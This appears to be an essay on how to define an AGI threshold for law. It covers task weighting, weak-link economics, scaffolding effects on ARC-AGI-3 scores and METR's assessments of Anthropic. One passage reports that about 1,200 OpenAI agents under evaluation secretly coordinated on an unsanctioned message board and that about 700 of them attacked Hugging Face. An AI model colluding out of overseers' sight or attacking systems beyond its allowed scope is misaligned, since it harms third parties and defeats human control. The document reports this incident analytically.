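The example system is ahead of humans in domains that make up 45 to 85 percent of the total, depending on the weights. Some writers think it is a mistake to look for the correct figure. In their view, "better than humans in most domains" is neither true nor false until someone chooses a set of tasks and a weight for each, so every total depends on those choices.

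Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, imagine building a single score for general intelligence by sorting thinking into types of task, weighting them, testing a system on each and combining the results, perhaps with a penalty for severe weaknesses. One scoring model might give the system 3.56, but there would always be an equally plausible model that gave it a very different score.

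The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that there is a single underlying quantity that could show which model is right. Seeing the shapes of objects in a cluttered room takes a lot of mental processing, but it isn't clear that this ability and skill at verbal puzzles are parts of the same thing. People also do well on only a small share of possible tasks. They can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, so a list of the things people care about already favours people.

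### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) states the sceptical view mathematically. It defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance and a limit on resources such as computing and time. The distribution weights each task by its probability of being drawn. A system must meet nine conditions, including autonomy and the ability to transfer what it learns. The condition closest to a "most domains" threshold is breadth, which requires success on at least a fixed share of tasks drawn from the distribution.

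Majumdar proves that the verdict on a system can change when only the distribution over tasks changes. He takes one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, and puts all the weight on one or the other. The proof is sound for breadth, but nobody would write a law around a single task, and the proof does not establish how often verdicts differ between lists that a drafter might seriously propose.

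He also argues that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can reverse a verdict. His proof shifts a little weight onto a task that the system fails, which assumes that such a task exists. It also works only if the shift is larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If a definition allows failure on 5 percent of tasks, a system that never fails on the original distribution still passes after any shift of up to 5 points. Tiny changes can therefore reverse the verdict only for systems already near the threshold. Reversing the example system's verdict takes a shift of 20 points from its strong domains to its weak ones under equal weights, but only 6 points in the other direction under the wage weights.

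A third theorem covers the case in which every distribution is allowed. A system's lowest possible average is then its score on its worst task, because all the weight could be on that task. For the example system that score is 0.1. Requiring success under every weighting therefore means judging a system by its weakest domain. Majumdar concludes that a claim about AGI must name a distribution or restrict which distributions count. A drafter can take the second option by setting limits on the weights without choosing exact ones.

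Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem, from computer science, to argue that no program can correctly decide for every possible system whether it is AGI. This is a weak objection to a legal test, because the theorem concerns programs that may run forever, while an examiner with a finite list of tasks and a time limit can run the system and check the results.

Majumdar argues for the paper's other conclusions but does not prove them. One is that predictions of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" because they lack formal meaning unless they specify the tasks and how to score them. But many forecasts do specify both. Khoja's forecast named a score on a published test, so it comes close to meeting Majumdar's standard.

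### Counting every possible problem

One way to avoid choosing which problems to count, and how much, is to include every possible problem and count them all equally. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that every prediction method then has the same average accuracy. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on the earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods, including "always say tasty" and "say the opposite of yesterday".

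| Wrong predictions out of three | Histories in which this happens, for every method |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |

Averaged over all possible histories, every prediction method has an error of one half, the same as tossing a coin. Whatever has happened so far, the next bowl is tasty in half of the remaining histories, so no prediction can beat any other. If people also follow some fixed method, they tie with every machine, so no machine can be better than humans overall.

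This tie depends on weighting every history equally. Equal weights amount to assuming that the past tells us nothing about the future, which makes learning impossible from the start. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say it was up to Wolpert to justify that assumption, and that he didn't. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* covers a related theorem about methods that search for the best solution. According to the paper, all such methods tie exactly when every problem in the set is equally likely and shuffling the scores among a problem's solutions always produces another problem in the set. It reports that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

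Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that doesn't depend on weights. They argue that any method that works from data alone will do badly in some situation where another method would do well. That gives sceptics a reason to expect every learning system to have weak spots, but these needn't be in any domain on a drafter's list.

### Weighting problems by simplicity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, also include every problem that a computer could pose, but they weight the problems unequally. There are infinitely many, so equal weights are impossible. In their framework an agent acts in an environment, which responds with observations and rewards. An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up:

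Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. This weighting is justified by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is a fairly complex environment with little weight, and it is useless in the simple ones.

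Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition, not a practical test.

A program's length also depends on the language it is written in (formally, the reference machine that runs it). Legg and Hutter note that changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But K is an exponent in the weights, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that there is no standard machine and that the choice can significantly affect results, though they still expected to be able to build a useful test.

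Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how bad the problem could be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which studies AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score. They proved that for any version of AIXI there is a reference machine on which it scores close to zero while other agents score close to 1. Their machine puts nearly all the weight on one environment. If the agent's first action there is the one AIXI would take, it never gets any reward again, and any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. On a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

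Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and arguably nobody would choose them, but there is no satisfactory account of which machines are natural. One proposal is to accept only machines that can translate to and from a standard machine with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. So Legg and Hutter's measure still requires a choice of weights, though the proofs don't show that sensible choices of machine would lead to very different assessments of real systems.

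### When the claimant picks the tasks

People can also choose tasks to get the answer they want. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones warns that when a definition is based on performance alone, the party making the claim also chooses the task set. The paper examines a claim, written to represent many real ones, that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

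On evidence from 2024 and 2025, this claim could hold only under a performance definition, and only with a favourable set of tasks. The systems reached only "Emerging", the first of DeepMind's levels. They also failed the ten-domain test, and the best 2025 competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored only 24 percent. Economic definitions could not settle the claim without evidence about AI replacing workers. The author chose the definitions, scored them and wrote the claim, and acknowledges that independent evaluators might score them differently.

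A company that wants to announce AGI benefits from a test made up of tasks its system does well. If passing the threshold triggered a ban, the company would instead benefit from tasks its system fails, while campaigners for a halt would want tasks it does well. This is a reason to let neither side choose the tasks.

### Vague rules that work anyway

Laws often rely on vague terms. British law defines dangerous driving largely as driving that falls far below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. This sets no exact point at which driving becomes dangerous, so some cases are borderline, but racing past a school at 100 miles an hour is clearly dangerous.

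Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by "almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If nearly every reasonable measure gives the same result for a system, it matters little that none of them is uniquely correct.

The comparison with driving has limits because jurors have seen thousands of drivers, while few people have a settled sense of what counts as "most domains" for a machine with uneven abilities. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft suggests how awkward such a term can be. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the original terms apparently let OpenAI decide when it had reached AGI, which affected Microsoft's rights. In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, for reasons they haven't explained, they changed the deal again so that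 the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones.

### Checking a verdict against many weightings

A case is clear if the verdict stays the same when the weights change. The simplest check is for dominance, where one side does at least as well as the other in every domain and better in at least one. In the ten-domain test, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven domains and the same in three, so any weighting that gives every domain some weight ranks GPT-5 higher. Reversing that ranking would require changing the list of domains.

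Similarly, a system that beats humans in every domain passes under every weighting, and one that loses in every domain fails under every weighting. A system with uneven abilities passes under some weightings and fails under others. Majumdar's suggestion of restricting the distributions helps here. Suppose people can't agree on exact weights but agree that each of the ten domains should count for between 5 and 20 percent. One can then calculate the smallest and largest share of the total weight that could fall on the domains where the system wins. If both are above half, the system clearly meets the threshold. If neither is, it clearly doesn't, and otherwise the case is disputed.

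The seven domains the example system wins make up as little as 40 percent of the total if its three weak domains get 20 percent each, and as much as 85 percent if they get 5 percent each. Because the share can fall below or above half, the verdict on the system is disputed.

One can also measure the share of all possible weightings under which the system passes, with no upper or lower limits on the weights. Cutting a line at nine random points gives ten pieces, whose lengths represent the weights of the ten domains. If the first seven pieces go to the domains the system wins, they cover more than half of the line exactly when at most six of the nine cuts fall in the first half. Each cut has an even chance of falling there, so the share equals the probability of at most six heads in nine coin tosses, which is 466/512, or about 91 percent.

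| System | Matches or beats professionals in | Share of weight, with limits of 5 and 20 percent | Share of all weightings that give it a majority | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking specialist | 1 of 10 | 5–20% | 0.2% | Clearly below |
| Example system | 7 of 10 | 40–85% | 91% | Disputed |
| Example system, with long projects raised to 1.0 | 8 of 10 | 60–90% | 98% | Clearly above |
| Successor that fails only at physical work | 9 of 10 | 80–95% | 99.8% | Clearly above |

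With these limits, any system that wins between three and seven of the ten domains is disputed.

A sceptic can rightly object that the limits are a choice too. If no domain could count for more than 15 percent, the example system's weak domains would have at most 45 percent of the weight, so it would clearly pass. Someone who weights domains by wages would want wider limits, because the wage weights give physical work 30 percent and mathematics only 2. With limits of 2 and 30 percent, the system that wins eight domains becomes disputed as well, but the hacking specialist still clearly fails and the system that wins nine still clearly passes. People who disagree about weights can often agree on limits, and rough agreement is enough to judge very strong or very narrow systems.

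The 91 percent figure treats every possible weighting as equally plausible, which is itself a choice of weights at a higher level, so it supports a ban on the example system less strongly than it appears to. Wolpert similarly defended equal weights by averaging over possible sets of weights, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald replied that the same doubt applies to how those sets are weighted.

The figure also depends on the list of domains. When the domains are regrouped into nine, of which the example system wins four, only 36 percent of weightings give it a majority. A fair check therefore has to cover several reasonable lists as well as many weightings. It can't cover every conceivable list, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another if all computable environments count. For any agent, one can build an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else.

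Every weighting can give the same wrong result if the measurements are wrong. A system that scores 0.98 in every domain fails under every weighting, but if the testers have underestimated it by 3 percent, it should have passed under all of them.

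## Do weak spots hold a system back?

People who judge a system by its average, lowest or highest scores partly disagree about a fact, namely whether one weak domain stops the system from making much use of its strengths. If it does, the lowest score is the best guide to what the system can do, and a halt can wait until that score rises. If the system can use its strengths despite the weakness, waiting for the lowest score to rise could be a serious mistake.

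There are good examples of both. Which one applies depends mostly on the job and on who else is working on it.

### When a job needs every step

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, even though nearly everything else on board worked. Economists use the accident to explain weak links, the steps in a process that limit the result however well the other steps go.

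In the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer introduced in 1993, the quality of a result is the product of the qualities of its steps. Ten steps done at 99 percent quality give a result of about 90 percent. If one step drops to 50 percent, the result drops to about 46 percent, and perfect work on the other nine raises it only to 50 percent. The geometric mean also multiplies scores, but a score of 1.8 can make up for a score of 0.6. In the O-ring model, no step can be better than perfect, so the other steps can't make up for a bad one.

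One missed criterion can be enough to get work rejected, which may be why systems that met 65 percent of Epoch AI's criteria produced no work that Epoch would accept. Suppose a manager rejects work that misses any of ten criteria. A system that meets each criterion 65 percent of the time, independently of the others, would have about 1 percent of its work accepted. At 95 percent per criterion, the manager would accept about 60 percent.

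For speed, the right summary depends on how the work is organized. On an assembly line with a separate station for each step, the slowest station sets the pace, so the minimum is the one to use. When one worker does the steps in turn, the harmonic mean is right. The right value of the exponent *p* is therefore a factual question for any particular job, although it looked like a matter of taste when the aim was to define AGI.

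A project might need one day of a professional's time in each of six domains: software, writing, scientific analysis, persuasion, running long projects and learning on the job. If we treat the example system's scores as speeds, it is faster than the professional in the first four domains and slower in the last two.

| Who does the work | Days |
|---|---|
| Professional alone | 6.0 |
| Example system alone | 7.2 |
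| System alone, if its four strong steps took no time at all | 3.9 |
| System, with a professional doing the two weak steps | 5.3 |
| The same pair, if the system's four strong steps took no time at all | 2.0 |

Working alone, the system is slower than the professional, even though it is ahead in four of the six domains. However much it improved in those four, the project would still take at least 3.9 days.

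The general formula, for a job in which AI leaves a share *s* of the work as slow as before and does the rest *k* times faster, is:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

If a job has twenty equal steps and AI makes ten of them instant, the job goes twice as fast. With seventeen instant steps it goes 6.7 times as fast, and with nineteen, twenty times. Because most of the gain comes from automating the last few steps, the Stanford economist Charles Jones expects it to take a long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that economic growth will speed up a lot only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

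Jones's favourite evidence is the computer. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), he points out that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the people at those desks are not 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide what to compute. Jones and Christopher Tonetti have tried to measure the effect. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation accounts for about half of past growth in their model, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk they gave.

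Their forecasts are cautious. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their paper's projection that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. He thinks weak links are most of the reason economists and AI companies expect such different outcomes. But the paper's forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) notes that growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. He expects at least 30 percent, because he thinks AI will take over the remaining steps sooner than Jones allows. He and Jones agree that weak links exist but disagree about how long they will stay weak. The history of computers can't settle that, since no earlier computer could learn to do the deciding.

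### When something else fills the gap

If a professional does the system's two weak steps, the example project takes 5.3 days instead of 7.2. Those steps are still the weakest part of the project, but the professional does them at a human level.

Gans and Goldfarb model this kind of sharing in *O-Ring Automation*. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply, and a machine that takes over one task leaves more time for the others. Suppose the worker has eight hours for four tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds 25 points to its quality, up to 100 percent. Spending two hours on each task brings all four to 50 percent and gives a result of about 6 percent. If a machine takes over one task and does it at only 40 percent, the worker has two hours and forty minutes for each of the others. That raises their quality to 67 percent and the result to about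 12 percent.

The result doubled even though the machine is worse than the worker at the task it took over. A second machine of the same quality would raise the result to 16 percent, but a third would cut it to 6 percent. As Gans and Goldfarb write, automating one task changes the return to automating the others. A system's score in one domain therefore isn't enough to tell whether people will use it there, or what will happen if they do.

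In some jobs, people have little left to do once a system does the part it is good at. If a hacker needs weeks to find a flaw and an hour to choose the target, a system that finds the flaw cuts his work to an hour.

Jones, whose work gives the best reasons to think weak spots slow AI down, writes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks". Building something requires every link to hold, but destroying it requires breaking only one. His example is an AI, superhuman at software engineering but weak elsewhere, that a criminal could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

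Attackers can also try again after they fail. Suppose an intrusion takes five steps and a system gets each one right half the time. A single attempt has about a 3 percent chance of success, but a hundred independent attempts have about a 96 percent chance of at least one success. The O-ring model describes a shuttle launch well because nobody can repeat a failed launch.

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents made up for their individual limits by working together. OpenAI was running the agents in a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined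 the attack, which lasted several days. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved individually.

A capability profile measured on one agent working alone would not have shown this. It is less clear how much adding agents helps in general. Copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so running many of them helps most when each has a small chance of success and can pass on what it finds. If they all lack an ability, adding more copies probably won't supply it.

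### Two assessments of Anthropic's models

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing goals that nobody intended. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training.

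This supports a floor rule, since outside experts concluded that what the models couldn't do kept people safe. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because "limited" could mean that the models had a few severe weak spots, or that they weren't strong enough at anything a catastrophe would require, and only the first would support a floor rule. The review was also relatively lightweight, by its own description, and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

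For the second, much deeper assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, and interviewed about fifteen employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI help would have been 1.2 times the old rate.

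People were still doing part of the research, so the models had a very large effect despite their weak spots. AI research is also the domain that Todd and others worry about most. If the estimate is right, a system can change how fast AI advances even if it is weak at some tasks.

The estimate is uncertain. The central figure on the benchmark index METR used is 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The tasks mostly had clear answers, and AI systems tend to be strongest on tasks of that kind.

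Even if the doubling is real, it could be close to a ceiling. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster coding shifts the constraint to computing power and experiment time. He also mentions informal staff reports that Anthropic's internal tools had made researchers twelve times as productive. Putting a twelvefold speed-up and an overall doubling into the formula gives an *s* of 0.45, so the two figures are consistent if AI has not sped up 45 percent of the research process at all. In that case, even perfect AI coders would raise the overall speed only from 2 to 2.2 times the old rate.

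But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and if the true figure is closer to three than twelve, the same calculation gives an *s* of 0.25 and a ceiling of four times the old rate. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a similar extrapolation, though he says bottlenecks may still appear or the estimates may be wrong.

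The next year or so should help to decide between these views. If Anthropic's models keep getting better at research tasks while overall progress stays near twice the old rate, something else is limiting progress. The limit may lie outside the AI, since a shortage of chips would slow down even a system with no weak spots.

A model can pose a low catastrophic risk and still cross a capability threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra describes a related threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, for dramatic acceleration. It doesn't depend on a list of domains, and applies when the company observes or expects progress twice as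 fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold on the basis of the progress it expects.

### What Fable 5.2 still does badly

It is hard to infer the current pattern of strengths and weaknesses from benchmark scores. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School and one of the researchers who introduced the "jagged frontier", gives one of the more detailed descriptions in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and gave it a series of unrelated jobs. His "most domains" threshold for AGI requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer.

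Mollick asked the model to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, and he could find no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on the first try. He also asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take him no more than twenty minutes a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, but suspected that a few hours of human work a week would cover what it couldn't do.

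The most informative test was recreating a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick asked the model to make the course enjoyable. Its first version was accurate but, he thought, joyless. After he complained, it produced a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of the poems without considering what Auden had written about them. Each correction took the model only minutes, and Mollick estimated that people would have needed months to build the finished site, but the model caught none of these problems itself.

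Both mechanisms appear in this project. Alone, the model would have produced a dull course that largely wasted its scholarship and programming. A few sentences of criticism from someone who knew what a good course looks like were enough for the course to benefit from nearly all of the model's strengths.

A longer project went worse. 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report on Mollick's tests, describes how Fable 5.2 led a group of AI agents that built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. The worlds varied in quality, and different teams kept choosing the same themes. Mollick told it to stop adding worlds and polish the ones it had. A few days later he found that it had set up a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules so that it could polish them properly. All the agents were poor at judging when to stop, so adding more of them hadn't fixed the problem.

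Mollick concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI. His evidence is one expert's impressions, with no human control group or blind grading, and his tests will be expensive to repeat. Downes (2026), commenting on Mollick's post, found the account convincing but couldn't try the model on such jobs because he couldn't afford to use it for more than a few minutes at a time.

If Mollick is right about where the weaknesses are, they cause problems for every rule that starts from a list of domains. Taste, judgment and catching one's own mistakes are part of nearly all skilled work. A system that lacks them does a little worse in every domain but may not come last in any, so its abilities can look even although an important one is missing. A drafter could add a "judgment" domain, but judgment would be hard to test apart from the work in which people use it.

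### Closing or moving

Mollick has described AI as jagged for years, but the weak spots he describes have changed. In April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he called OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 a form of "Jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas but so unreliable that it often took a human expert to find out where they worked. In an interview with Sana Labs, the host remarked that models could win gold at mathematics olympiads before they could reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". By November 2026, Mollick wrote that the jaggedness was no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, which made it harder to describe.

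Poor taste was probably a weakness in 2025 too, but nobody paid it much attention while the models were still getting facts wrong. His use of the same label in both years may therefore reflect a shift in attention rather than gaps that moved. Any uneven profile has a lowest point, and when that one rises, the next lowest gets the attention. So having a weakest spot doesn't show that jaggedness will last. It matters more whether that spot is still below what the job requires.

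Real systems seem to be improving fast at running long projects, one of the example system's weak domains. *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (Mollick, 2026) describes June tests of an earlier Fable model in which the longest jobs lasted up to a dozen hours. By November, according to 凤凰网, an Anthropic engineer had used Fable 5.2 to direct more than a thousand agents for eight days, producing a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop. The two jobs aren't directly comparable, because the second was the developer's own demonstration and used far more agents.

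*The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system. Solving it can make many abilities useful at once. In the six-day project, raising the example system's score for learning on the job from 0.4 to 1.1 would cut its time from 7.2 days to 5.7, making it faster than the professional. Doubling its software score, which is already high, would save a third of a day.

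The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose clips scores at a ceiling, which can hide a growing gap between a system's best and worst domains. Suppose a system is 6 standard deviations above people in its best domain and 1 above in its worst, and its successor is 20 above and 2.5 above. The gap has more than tripled, but with a ceiling of 3, the index falls from 1.0 to 0.25, as if the system's abilities had become much more even. This will happen more often as models become too capable for their tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

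A better test would use two sets of tasks. Examiners would repeat the first set every few months, with the same human baseline and no ceiling on scores, to see whether known weak spots are shrinking. The second set would be new each time, written by people trying to find tasks the latest system fails, and examiners would record how long the search took. If the weak spots are only moving, scores on the first set will rise while new failures stay as easy to find as before. Informal evidence suggests that the weak spots are shrinking. In 2025, a question about the spelling of a fruit was enough to reveal a failure, whereas Mollick had to set up whole projects to find the weaknesses of Fable 5.2.

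Examiners could also measure how much a person adds by giving the same projects to the system alone, to professionals alone and to the two together. If the pair does much better than the system alone, a weak spot is holding the system back and the person is making up for it. When the person's help stops improving the result, the weak spot no longer matters for that kind of work, even if the system still scores low in some domain.

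## Do weak spots covered by tools and scaffolding count as limits?

Scaffolding, the software around a model, can cover an AI system's weak spots as well as a person can. A model that falls well short of a threshold on its own may meet it once somebody adds scaffolding, so a drafter has to decide whether the law should apply the threshold to the model alone or to the two together.

### What scaffolding does

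Engineers often call scaffolding a harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines a harness as all the code and settings other than the model. This includes the tools a model can use, the files and browsers it works in, automatic checks, and rules for assigning jobs to models.

Forgetting is a common weakness because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a job exceeds that limit, the scaffolding can drop the oldest text, replace it with a summary, or keep notes for the model to reread. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, gave a small OpenAI model short tasks in which it saw a fact early and needed it later, with ten possible answers. The model was right every time when it had the full history, and also when the scaffolding had dropped the fact but the model could look it up again. When the fact was dropped and the model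 couldn't look it up, it was right 7.5 percent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

For arithmetic, the model writes a short program, a computer runs it, and the scaffolding passes the result back, but the model still has to choose the right calculation.

To reduce errors, a second copy of the model can review the first one's work, or the system can make several attempts and pick the best. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. A single attempt solved about 68 percent of the tasks on average. With five attempts, the system solved 72 percent when the model chose its own best answer and 82 percent when the benchmark's tests were used to choose. If the failures had been random and independent, at least one of the five attempts would have succeeded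 on over 99 percent of the tasks. But the models failed some tasks on every attempt, which left no correct answer for a checker to choose.

For long projects, a task manager divides the work into steps, gives each step to a fresh copy of the model and passes on a summary of what the earlier copies did, so each copy has only a short job. The task manager doesn't supply judgment about what is worth doing, which Fable 5.2 lacked when Mollick asked it to polish its worlds.

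### Three readings of a threshold

A threshold for "an AI system" could apply to the bare model, to the best system that exists today, or to the best system that someone could build with modest effort. OpenAI's Charter refers to systems that "outperform humans", which most naturally means systems that exist. Sanders and Casar's definition, however, covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" broad human-level ability, so a system could be illegal because of an improvement that nobody has made yet.

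Even a "bare" model is tested with a little scaffolding, because every test needs software to show the model the questions and collect its answers, and that software affects the score. The bare model seems the easiest to test because it doesn't change after training, but testers still have to decide how little scaffolding to use.

Judging by the best existing system raises a different problem. One harness may be best for programming and another for research, so combining the highest score in each domain can describe a system that nobody has. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about crediting one model with another's work. OpenAI announced a Navier–Stokes proof within days of claims that its GPT-6 Astra was AGI, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, which Astra then formalised and checked. Still, someone could build the combined system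 by adding a program that sends each job to the best model and harness. Under the "easily modified" reading, the combination might count even if nobody had built it.

### One model, two scores

The clearest example of scaffolding changing a result is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and, without instructions, has to work out what its actions do, what counts as winning, and how to get there. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The best AI model at the time of release scored 0.5 percent.

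If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, the system earns a score of (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above human level. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level earns nothing.

A score of 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to reach than the term "human level" implies. The baseline for each game level is roughly the median performance among people who finished it, and few people match that on every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 percent on the 25 public games.

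In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a non-public set of games with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with a "provider adapter". The standard harness keeps the model's visible replies, which can include notes, but discards its private reasoning. It also drops the oldest part of the history when the history gets too long. The adapter keeps the model's reasoning state between requests and summarises old material instead of dropping it.

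The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |

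The adapter runs were also cheaper. OpenAI had studied an earlier model on the benchmark's public games, and it explains that a model without its past reasoning has to work out the game again before every move.

To find out which part of the adapter matters most, Lencevicius ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games, changing one component at a time. The average score was 9 with the standard harness and 72 with the adapter. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them brought the score to 63 with the standard harness's one-sentence invitation to take notes, and to 36 without it. These figures are rough because each comes from a single run per game, and two runs of one game with the same harness scored 58 and 18. He also chose games where the adapter was already known to help.

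### Which score a regulator should use

ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it gives every company's model the same simple interface, and that a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. The shared interface makes the harness useful for comparing companies. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported standard scores of 81.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. With adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.7 for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. That is probably an adapter score too, since the page's figures for the other two models match their adapter scores. If so, adapters shrink the gap between the best and worst of these models from 31.4 points to 2.5.

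For a law worded like Sanders and Casar's, the adapter score is the right one. Switching from the standard harness to the adapter took no new training, and the model cost less to run with the adapter. The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect. Human players remember why they made their last move, but under the standard harness the model doesn't, unless it wrote the reason in its notes.

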